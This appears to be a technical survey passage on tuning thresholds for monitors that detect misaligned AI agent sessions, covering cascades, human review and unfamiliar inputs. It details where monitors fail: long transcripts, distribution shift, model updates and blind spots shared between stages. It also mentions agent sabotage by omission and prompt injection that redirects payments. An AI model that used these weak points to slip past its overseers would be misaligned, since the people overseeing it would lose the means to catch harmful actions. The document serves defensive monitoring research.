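Schirmer and colleagues tested conformal risk control and the high-confidence method on mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a smaller Mistral model solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of their reasoning. Both methods kept false alarms within the limit, but conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions because its threshold was less strict.

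They also compared the two methods with e-valuators, which combine the whole history of scores into a sequential statistical test. The e-valuators sometimes caught more wrong solutions but caught them much later. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through a solution, which matters if the operator wants to stop an agent before it does damage. One of the two e-valuators also exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model.

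Calibration can make any of these scores meet a false alarm limit, but the quality of the score had a large effect on detection. On one set of harmful outputs, a classifier trained for that kind of data caught nearly all of them. On another set, the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80%. Replacing the separate reasoning scorer with the Mistral model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute, reduced detection from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm limit of about 30%.

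When Schirmer and colleagues set a limit on misses instead, the monitors met it, but a low limit led to many false alarms. The researchers knew of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guaranteed a miss rate. Positives were common in these tests. Even Claude got one problem in ten wrong, which is a thousand times the prevalence in the running example.

### Guarantees that require no monitoring

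These formulas measure each error within its own class. If the operator instead counts misses as a share of all sessions, a monitor that passes every session can meet the limit, and a formal guarantee does not prevent this. The limit on selective risk discussed earlier has the same problem.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply conformal risk control to agents that operate a mobile phone. A model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes. Actions that score at or below a threshold τ run automatically. A second model handles the rest and can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort. The system uses the highest τ for which:

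(harmful actions allowed to run + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of proposed actions in the tuning sample, harmful or not. With a 1% limit, the formula limits harmful actions that run to 1% of all proposed actions, including those that never run. Feng and colleagues instead explain the limit as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

When harm is rare, the system can meet either version of the limit without blocking anything. Suppose the company in the running example tunes this rule on 100,000 sessions containing ten positives. Letting every session through gives 11/100,001, or about 0.01%, far below the 1% limit. The rule therefore sets τ to its maximum, and the system escalates nothing and misses every positive.

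Kotte gives a formula for the minimum abstention needed to meet an error limit. If the error rate without abstention is μ and the limit on the error rate among answered cases is α, any method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases. When μ is below α, it need not abstain at all. On one task Kotte tested, extracting data into a structured format, the average error rate was 3.3%, so a 10% limit required no abstention.

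The experiments in *CORA* show a milder version of the same problem. In a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% limit, the calibrated threshold was 0.952. It let 90.0% of actions run, and harmful actions that ran made up 2.4% of the total. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 let 85.8 to 89.0% run, and harmful actions that ran made up 0.6 to 1.9% of the total. The calibrated threshold was looser than any of the fixed ones because the 5% limit allowed it. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, it let about four percentage points more actions run but allowed more than four times as much harm.

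An agent may meet such a limit without a guard. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, GPT-5 without a safeguard carried out harmful actions on 0.4% of steps, which would satisfy a 1% limit. Feng and colleagues attribute this low rate to the agent being extremely cautious or stopping early. An operator cannot learn from either explanation how many harmful actions a monitor would catch.

When positives are rare, the remedy is to limit the error rate among positives instead of the rate over all cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to attacks in which hidden text on a web page or in an email changes a field in an agent's request to another program, such as the recipient of a payment. A violation is an attacked field that gets through. The violation rate over all fields equals the share of fields under attack multiplied by the violation rate among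 attacked fields, so it can be low just because attacks are rare. In one test, a 10% limit on violations across all fields led to an overall rate of 2.9%, but every attacked field that named a recipient or account got through. If the operator calibrates on attacked fields only, the guarantee no longer depends on how common attacks are.

Pooling several kinds of positive can hide failures in one of them. Rahman and colleagues needed about 300 password and credential fields to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, but they had only about 91, enough for a limit of about 3%. They therefore pooled these fields with other high-risk ones, so the guarantee covers only the pool's average error rate. If that average is limited to α, a group that makes up a share p of the pool could have an error rate as high as α/p. For a monitor tuned on five equally large families of positives,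 a 5% limit on the overall miss rate would allow a 25% miss rate in one family.

The company could instead guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% for each of the five families. To be 95% confident that all five guarantees hold, it can divide δ equally among them. It then needs at least 90 positives per family, or 450 in total.

### Counting steps or whole sessions

The rate also depends on what the operator counts as one case. If each step of a benign session has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

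1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this gives 40% for ten steps, as mentioned earlier, and 64% for twenty. Real steps are rarely independent, because a harmless habit that looks suspicious once tends to recur. Gao points out that if we don't know how the steps are related, we can say only that the rate per session is between p and np. For ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%.

The operator can avoid the problem by taking the highest score in each session and setting the threshold on those maximums. This accounts for any relationship between the steps, as long as the tuning sessions resemble later ones. Schirmer and colleagues likewise count a whole output as one false alarm if any step crosses the threshold.

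Each session then counts as only one case. A sample of 59 sessions with 78 steps each contains about 4,600 scores, but n for the order-statistic rule is still 59. It can be smaller if several sessions repeat the same task. One of Gao's test sets had 2,237 scored browser actions from 173 completed runs, but these covered only 28 independent benign tasks.

### Four monitors tested with fixed thresholds

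Gao applied the order-statistic rule to monitors that make four different predictions. On the MUP benchmark, the monitor predicts whether a user's request is high-stakes. On LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. The planted-instruction test described earlier comes from the third benchmark, AgentDojo. On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task.

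For each monitor, Gao set thresholds that should keep false alarms below 5% and below 10% with 95% confidence, then tested them on separate data. The table shows monitors that combine an activation probe with information from the visible text.

| Benchmark | Benign tuning cases | Ranking score | False alarms and detection, 5% limit | False alarms and detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
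| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both limits, and none of the monitors achieved it. Adding the probe to the text-based monitor did raise detection at the 5% limit, from 38% to 64% on MUP and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

AUROC, the ranking score, was a poor guide to detection. The AgentDojo probe mentioned earlier had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 positives at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit. The probe averages activations over the whole request. Its AUROC is for individual attempts, whereas Gao measured detection on cases that each grouped up to ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as positive if at least one attempt was harmful.

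A monitor can rank sessions well overall and still detect nothing at a strict false-alarm limit. Suppose 8% of benign sessions score above every positive and the other 92% score below every positive. A random positive then outscores a random benign session 92% of the time, so the ranking score is 0.92. But a threshold that allows 5% false alarms falls within the top 8% of benign sessions, above every positive, so the monitor detects none of them. The ranking score weights all pairs of positive and benign sessions equally, while detection at a strict limit depends on how the positives compare with the few highest-scoring benign sessions.

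Gao separates three causes of failure, each with a different remedy. On ST-WebAgentBench, there were too few tuning cases. The order-statistic rule needs 29 benign cases for a 10% limit on false alarms and 59 for a 5% limit, but Gao had 23. The whole policy therefore abstained, meaning it set no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao doesn't count its zero false alarm rate on the test data as a success, because a monitor that is switched off would have the same rate.

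A sample just large enough to justify a threshold can also reduce detection. With 69 benign cases on MUP, the only threshold that met the 5% limit was the highest benign score in the sample. The expected false alarm rate at that threshold is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, which is less than a third of the rate the operator was willing to accept. A larger sample would have justified a lower threshold, which would have allowed more detections.

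LASR had enough tuning cases, but the scores of the two classes overlapped. Even when Gao dropped the confidence margin and aimed directly for 5% false alarms, the activation probe detected only about 75% of refusals. More tuning data would not fix the overlap. The developer needs a better monitor, possibly one trained for the threshold the operator will use.

Gao tried such a method on LASR, training the probe to separate the classes only in the range of 0 to 10% false alarms. The ranking score fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The probe with the higher ranking score was therefore the worse choice for this limit. The result is tentative because Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

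On AgentDojo, the data had changed between tuning and testing. Gao expected, with 95% confidence, that the threshold for the 10% limit would produce a false alarm rate of at most 8.9%. The main activation probe produced 14 false alarms on 75 benign cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor produced 15 (20.0%). If the tuning and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The operator has to tune the threshold again on data that resemble current use, because a larger sample from the old distribution would not help.

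In AgentDojo, every correct detection by the main monitors at the 5% limit came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. The text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on Slack tasks, so Slack users would have been interrupted far more often than average.

Gao's study has several limitations. The models were small, with three to seven billion parameters in the cases that involved agents or refusals, and larger models may give clearer signals. AgentDojo had too few positives, as noted earlier, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 benign test cases instead of the 29 Gao required. Gao designed the analysis for MUP and LASR after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, although detection at the 5% limit was still 71% on the 762 that did not.

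The AgentDojo results depend heavily on grouping ten attempts into one case. When Gao used only the first attempt and reset the threshold, the text-based monitor detected five of 14 positives at the 5% limit, compared with two of 38 when all ten attempts counted. The detection rate may therefore differ for a company whose agents run each task once. The study also can't show how often monitors fail in general, because the four benchmarks are not a random sample and none tests for unprompted deception or sabotage.

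## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person

The two thresholds determine which sessions the monitor escalates to the second stage. The amount of harm this prevents also depends on whether those sessions merit further review and how often the second stage judges them correctly.

### How a cascade works

A cascade is a series of classifiers in which one that uses few resources decides the easy cases and sends the rest to one that uses more. A monitor with a pass threshold and an alarm threshold is the first stage of a cascade, and the second stage makes the final decision on the sessions the monitor escalates.

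If the first stage costs c₁ per session, the second costs c₂, and the monitor escalates a share e of sessions, the average cost per session is c₁ + e × c₂. An activation probe's c₁ is close to zero, so a cascade that starts with one and escalates 1% of sessions costs about 1% as much as running the second stage on every session, provided the escalated sessions are of average length.

### Which sessions to escalate

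The simplest routing rule is a symmetric band, in which the operator picks one decision threshold and escalates every session whose score is within a fixed distance of it. For more flexibility, the operator can set the pass and alarm thresholds independently. The operator can also set only a budget, escalate the highest-scoring sessions until the budget runs out, and pass the rest.

Suppose the company in the running example can review 2,000 cases a month. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the invented scores from the earlier plot of miss rate against share escalated, with values interpolated between the plotted points. We assume that reviewers make no mistakes and keep the earlier costs of 100,000 for a miss, 200 for a false alarm and 10 for a review.

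| Rule | Alarms without review | Positives among the 2,000 reviews | Positives passed | Harmless sessions stopped | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sessions on each side of the 1% threshold | 9,079 | 2 | 19 | 9,000 | 3.8 million |
| Two free thresholds, set for the lowest cost | 3,600 | 5 | 27 | 3,500 | 3.4 million |
| The 2,000 highest scores | 0 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 3.8 million |

Reviewers find 62 positives under the budget rule and two under the symmetric band. The two rules have similar costs only because the symmetric band leaves most positives to automatic alarms, which also stop 9,000 harmless sessions. If a false alarm costs 1,000 instead of 200, the symmetric band costs about 11 million a month, while the budget rule still costs 3.8 million. The best pair of free thresholds then moves up until few or no sessions set off an alarm, and the band between them sends reviewers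 nearly the same sessions as the budget rule.

Which sessions to review first depends on what the monitor would do without a review. If it can raise alarms, reviewing a session with probability p of misaligned behavior is worth min(pM, (1 − p)F) − R. This value is highest where passing the session and raising an alarm have the same expected loss, at a probability of about 0.002 here. If the monitor can only pass or escalate, a review is worth pM − R, which keeps rising with p, so the most suspicious sessions should be reviewed first.

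Which sessions count as "most uncertain" also depends on whether the monitor's scores are correct probabilities. If half of its training examples were positives, a raw score of 0.5 looks most uncertain but corresponds to a probability of 0.0001. The 2,000 sessions nearest that score would contain a positive about once every five months. If the scores were correct probabilities, nearly every session would score far below 0.5, so the 2,000 sessions nearest 0.5 would be almost the same as the 2,000 most suspicious.

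### Cascades that start with a probe

An early cascade shows how this problem can go unnoticed on balanced test data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent the k% nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the probe's and language model's scores for those cases. They also tried sending the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, but choosing those nearest the median performed most consistently.

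Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two classes. In the running example, the median falls among hundreds of thousands of ordinary sessions. With the invented scores, the 2,000 sessions nearest the median would contain about 0.01 positives, or one every eight years.

On the balanced data, the cascade typically matched a language model's ranking score with a half to a third of the compute. For one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, running it on only 40% of the cases worked as well as running it on all of them. Adding a model weaker than the probe also improved the ranking, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But the cascade did not beat the strongest language model. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest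 using probes as a first filter at false alarm rates of 20 to 40%, where the probes catch far more. In the running example, that would send at least 200,000 sessions a month to the second stage.

In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues reported a cascade that used the two-threshold rule on requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks, and 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic. They chose these weights because they wanted almost never to flag ordinary requests but could accept occasional flags on security questions. They also cite the rarity of attacks, although the paper says "true negatives are very rare", evidently meaning real attacks.

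These weights count the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, so a 10% miss rate on one set of attacks counts as much as a 1% false alarm rate on one set of ordinary traffic. The ratio for individual errors is different because positives are rare. If one session in 10,000 is a positive, a single miss counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms. The costs in the running example imply a ratio of 500.

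With an earlier weight of 1 on misses, the probe that was later selected missed 17% of short attacks and flagged 0.2% of ordinary short requests. Raising the weight to 5 reduced the miss rate to 9% but increased the share of ordinary requests flagged to 0.7%.

To find the best cascade, Kramár and colleagues sort the cases by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then have the probe classify cases as harmless instead, starting from the lowest score and moving up, and record how the weighted error changes. They do the same from the highest score down, with the probe classifying cases as attacks. Decisions at one end don't affect the other, so at each step they can choose whichever change adds the least error per language model call saved, whereas a symmetric band would force both ends to move together.

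The cascade of the paper's selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. In the paper's main figure, the probe sends 8% of cases to Flash at the point with the lowest error, though an appendix puts this share at about 3%. If the cases sent were of average length, sending 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on every case, so the 1/50 figure probably describes a cheaper point on the curve or shorter cases.

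Beyond the lowest-error point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error, because the model got some cases wrong that the probe had right. Flash was a better second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, although Pro is larger and more capable. Most points on the curves have wide, overlapping 95% intervals. The researchers traced the curves by varying the thresholds on the test data, which slightly favors the cascade.

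This cascade reads only users' prompts to detect misuse of a model. An agent's sabotage may be spread over a long session, and the agent may be trying to hide it. Attacks made up more than a third of the test cases, so the share sent to the second stage may differ when misbehavior is rare. The weights also suit a service in which a false positive can block a customer, rather than one that only sends flagged sessions to review.

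The second stage of a cascade may not be the more accurate one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) tests an activation probe on a model called Beam. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in the tuning data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. The probe flagged 5.44% of benign test sessions. The researchers did not test a cascade, but if Kimi K3 made the final decision on every passage at that threshold, the cascade could catch no more than 72.7% of harmful passages. To catch more, the operator could loosen the second stage's threshold or let the probe's highest scores raise alarms directly.

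The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the same elaborate process labeled both its training data and the test data. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false alarm rates. The language models also flagged fewer of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.03% for Kimi K3, compared with 0.56% for the probe), although they scored whole sessions while the probe scored every token. A second stage could therefore help clear false alarms even if it catches fewer positives by itself. Like the Gemini study, this one covers misuse by users, and the researchers leave open how the probe would perform against a model that tries to evade it.

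### When both stages miss the same cases

The earlier formula uses a single miss rate m, which doesn't account for the reviewer missing more of the cases that also confuse the monitor. In the earlier example, lowering the pass threshold sends ten more positives to review at a cost of about 400,000. If the reviewer catches eight of them, in line with an average miss rate of 20%, the company saves 800,000. But these ten looked fairly harmless to the monitor. If they look harmless to the reviewer for the same reason, the reviewer may catch only four, and the saving would just cover the cost of the reviews.

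Shared blind spots matter less for the 80 positives with high scores. A reviewer who misses the same cases as the monitor should do better than average on these, because the monitor gave the hard cases low scores.

In the Gemini results, both stages did worst on the same two categories of attack. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories and 26% of attacks that develop over several messages, while Flash missed 21% and 14%. These rates don't show whether both missed the same individual attacks. On a set of known techniques for getting around safeguards, Flash missed 9% and the probe only 2%, so escalating those cases could make the results worse.

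AI reviewers in other fields also share blind spots. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers and had several AI systems review them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. The planted errors may not resemble natural ones, so the share that every system misses could be higher or lower in real papers.

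*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that check clinical notes. The researchers changed what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it had and how they worded the prompt, and had an optimizer rewrite the prompt. Each change made the model more or less likely to report an omission, but none made detection good enough to use. An agent can sabotage work by leaving something out, such as a safety check or a warning in its final report, and running the same reviewing model several times may not help catch these omissions.

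People may make different mistakes, but they also miss many errors. The clinical paper cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, with similar rates for omissions and factual errors. The study used a different task and different texts, so it is only weak evidence that people are better at noticing omissions.

### Human reviewers and rare targets

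People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). In a later baggage experiment, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives when half of the bags contained one and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did.

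Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work were found by all six. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two readings.

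There are two main explanations for why people miss rare targets. They stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Some misses may also be accidental button presses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always press the "absent" button can come to press it too quickly.

In the running example, 0.8% of flagged sessions are positives, close to the 1% in these experiments. If the company escalates 5% of sessions, the queue contains 90 positives instead of 80, but their share falls to 0.18%. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of positives in the shorter queue and 30% in the longer one. They would catch 64 positives in the shorter queue and 63 in the longer one, which has five times as many sessions to read.

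Each kind of misbehavior is rarer than misbehavior as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees reward hacking may still miss a much rarer kind of sabotage.

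Asking several people to judge each case doesn't always reduce missed targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's labels lowered most error rates, but people still missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their labels did not lower the miss rate. This is because a majority vote reduces misses only when each person misses fewer than half of the targets. If three people each miss 30% of targets independently, a majority vote misses about 22%, but if each misses 55%, the vote misses 57%. Escalating whenever any one of the three is suspicious would lower that 57% to 17%, but would cause more false alarms.

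### Planting known positives in the queue

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce these misses, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. The successful method interrupted the search with short runs of cases in which targets were common and told people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms.

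Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the known targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had one. The researchers mixed in 50 displays with a known T and showed students where it was after they answered. This helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a significant rise in false alarms.

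The benefit did not carry over to other targets. When students looked for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but not more Os. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often. If a company plants only sessions in which the sabotaging agent mentions its instructions, reviewers may learn to look for such mentions and get no better at finding anything else. The planted sessions should cover every kind of misbehavior the company wants to catch, including some that leave few obvious clues.

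At the same ratio of planted to ordinary cases, the company would add about 2,000 planted sessions to its queue of 10,079. The extra reviews would cost about 20,000 a month. If the planted sessions reduced the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to 20%, reviewers would catch eight more positives, worth 800,000. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. The company could also use the planted sessions to estimate m, though the estimate would be rough at first. If reviewers missed 15 of 50, the 95% interval would run from 18% to 45%.

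Other remedies have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not help screeners catch more cancers than having two people screen every case. Kunar and colleagues told volunteers, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers. The volunteers then missed fewer but raised more false alarms, and they did not get better at telling images with cancer from those without. Reminding volunteers of the task's medical importance did reduce misses.

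All of these experiments used images, and reviewers who read transcripts may respond differently. A language model that judges each session separately has no record of how rare positives were in earlier sessions, so it should not become less careful in this way.

### Reviewer load and full queues

The number of full-time reviewers an operator needs is:

reviewers = sessions × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ (60 × working hours per month)

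The table applies this to 1,000,000 sessions a month, with each reviewer reading for 160 hours.

| Sessions escalated | Reviews per month | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 26 | 52 | 156 |
| 8% | 80,000 | 42 | 83 | 250 |

Escalating 8% of cases may be cheap if the second stage is a language model, but human review would require a large staff.

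A score that better separates right from wrong decisions can reduce the review load. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that meets a reliability target with the least review, then test it on held-out cases. They tested 16 AI systems on audits of patient records. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

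If sessions arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the backlog grows every month. Suppose the company can review 9,000 of its 10,079 flagged sessions each month. After six months, about 6,500 are waiting, and a newly flagged session waits about three weeks. Because sessions arrive unevenly, some have to wait even when reviewers can keep up on average. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and review times, the average number waiting is u²/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. About three sessions are waiting on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and about 18 at 95%.

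The operator has to decide in advance what happens to sessions that nobody can read in time. Holding them delays harmless work, and passing them unread raises the real miss rate without changing any threshold. Hurrying the reviewers is likely to raise m. If reviewers can read only 2,000 of the 10,079 flagged sessions, they will see about 62 positives if they start with the highest scores, but only about 16 if they read in order of arrival.

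A language model can also screen the monitor's escalations before they reach the reviewers. Suppose the monitor escalates 5% of sessions, including 90 positives, to a model that flags 90% of those positives and 4% of the benign sessions. The reviewers then receive about 2,080 sessions, 81 of them positives. If they miss 20% of those positives, they would catch 65, compared with 50 if they read the monitor's 2,000 highest-scoring sessions directly. Even if the model flags only four of the ten positives that the monitor would have missed at a 1% threshold, the reviewers would still catch about 61.

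## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs and after changes

A threshold tuned on a sample of sessions is justified only for similar sessions. Developers keep giving agents new models, tools and tasks, and they change the monitors. Operators therefore need a way to recognize sessions unlike those in the sample and a plan for resetting thresholds after such changes.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A session is unfamiliar, or novel, when it is unlike anything in the monitor's training and tuning data. This differs from an ambiguous session, such as one in which an agent deletes a log file during a cleanup task and may be tidying up or hiding evidence. Hendrickx and colleagues list sources of unfamiliar cases, including gaps in the training data, inputs built to mislead the classifier, broken sensors and gradual drift.

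A score near 0 or 1 suggests that a case isn't ambiguous, but it doesn't show whether the case is familiar. A simple activation probe measures position along a single direction, so a session can differ from every training example in all other directions without changing its score. Calibration doesn't solve this. Even if one in 1,000 tuning sessions with a score of 0.001 was positive, that frequency may not hold for kinds of sessions missing from the tuning sample.

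*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that a confidence cutoff can fail completely. In its example, some inputs belong to a class missing from training, and the known classes are equally likely for every input. The classifier's confidence is then the same for all inputs, however likely each one is to belong to the missing class, so no cutoff can separate the unfamiliar inputs from the rest. Rabanser and Papernot found a milder version of the problem in experiments that included a cancer detector tested on images from a different hospital system. As the data moved further from the training data, the classifiers became confidently wrong, and abstaining no longer left them with the easy cases.

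Whether an input is novel depends on the training data, not on the monitor's answer, so a separate filter can check for novelty. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, an operator can add such a filter to an existing classifier, but the filter cannot use the classifier's mistakes.

### Combining confidence and novelty

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for abstaining on both kinds of case. The classifier should abstain if:

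(1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) + c_out × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

Here e(x) is the probability that the classifier's best answer is wrong if x is a familiar kind of input. P_in(x) and P_out(x) measure how common inputs like x are among familiar and unfamiliar cases. The penalty is c_in for abstaining on a familiar case, c_out for deciding an unfamiliar one, and 1 − c_in − c_out for a wrong answer on a familiar case. The left side is the expected penalty for deciding and the right side is the penalty for abstaining, both divided by P_in(x). If c_out is 0, this becomes Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out sum to 1, the decision depends only on how novel x is.

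Nobody knows P_out in advance, so Narasimhan and colleagues either substitute an existing novelty score for the ratio or estimate the ratio from unlabelled traffic and a set of inputs known to be familiar. Performance depends heavily on the choice of score. In tests with ImageNet photographs as the familiar inputs, one novelty score beat earlier methods on five of eight collections of unfamiliar images, while another did worse than plain confidence on all eight.

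Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, combine the two kinds of information by multiplying them. Their method, SIRC, abstains when C falls below a cutoff:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is the classifier's confidence, S₁max is its highest possible value, and S₂ is a familiarity score. The method assumes that S₁ is higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs. It also assumes that S₂ is lower for unfamiliar inputs but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation.

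For a session that a monitor would pass, S₁max − S₁ is p, the estimated probability of misaligned behavior. SIRC multiplies p by about 1.05 if the session has average familiarity and by 8.4 if it is five standard deviations below average. But if a language model rates a session's suspicion at 0, the product is 0 however unfamiliar the session is, and SIRC passes it. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule avoids this by adding the two terms instead of multiplying them.

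Both papers count every decision on an unfamiliar input as an error. This makes sense when a pet classifier receives a photograph of a car, because none of its labels is right. But an unfamiliar agent session is still either positive or benign, and usually benign, so a monitor can label it correctly. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) studies a case closer to monitoring, in which the inputs change but the set of labels doesn't. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats both cases in one framework.

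The rule is easy to adapt. Let u be the probability that a session is unfamiliar and q the share of positives among unfamiliar sessions. If the monitor's score carries no information about those sessions, the operator should escalate when:

(1 − u)p + uq > R/M

With the costs used earlier, R/M is 0.0001. A session with p = 0.00001 and an even chance of being unfamiliar (u = 0.5) should go to review if q, the share of unfamiliar sessions that are positives, is more than about 0.019%, roughly twice the usual prevalence. Both u and q are guesses until reviewers have read some unfamiliar sessions.

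### Long sessions

A change in input length is easy to overlook. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts and also tested the probes on very long ones. The long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
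| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Probe using a weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| The same probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Probe using the highest average in any short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first two probes fail in the same ways as the simple rules for combining scores over a long session. The highest-token probe catches every long attack only because it flags nearly everything, while averaging hides a short attack. Training on long prompts fixed both problems but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The short-window probe needed no long training examples. The long prompts were short requests surrounded by whole code repositories, so the content changed along with the length.

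Language models that read transcripts can also fail on long sessions. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors on a simulated bank-transfer task, lengthening the transcripts with email and file searches. The monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues report that beyond about 30,000 tokens, the monitors rated benign transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones. In the detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two average scores shrinks to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Moving the threshold helps little when the scores overlap this much.

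Yang and colleagues restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most violations by having one model list the relevant facts and another judge only that list. They wrote separate instructions for each of the four violations in the test, so the monitor had been told what to look for. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle much longer transcripts, but an operator still has to test a monitor on transcripts of the length it will face. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to judge at least 80% of the transcripts in which an agent split a large payment into smaller ones. The operator should escalate any session the monitor refuses to score.

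### When the monitored model changes

An activation probe reads the internals of a particular model, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if the text stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates of public models. Each threshold flagged about 1% of benign prompts before the update. Afterwards, the false alarm rate had at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fallen by more than half in one.

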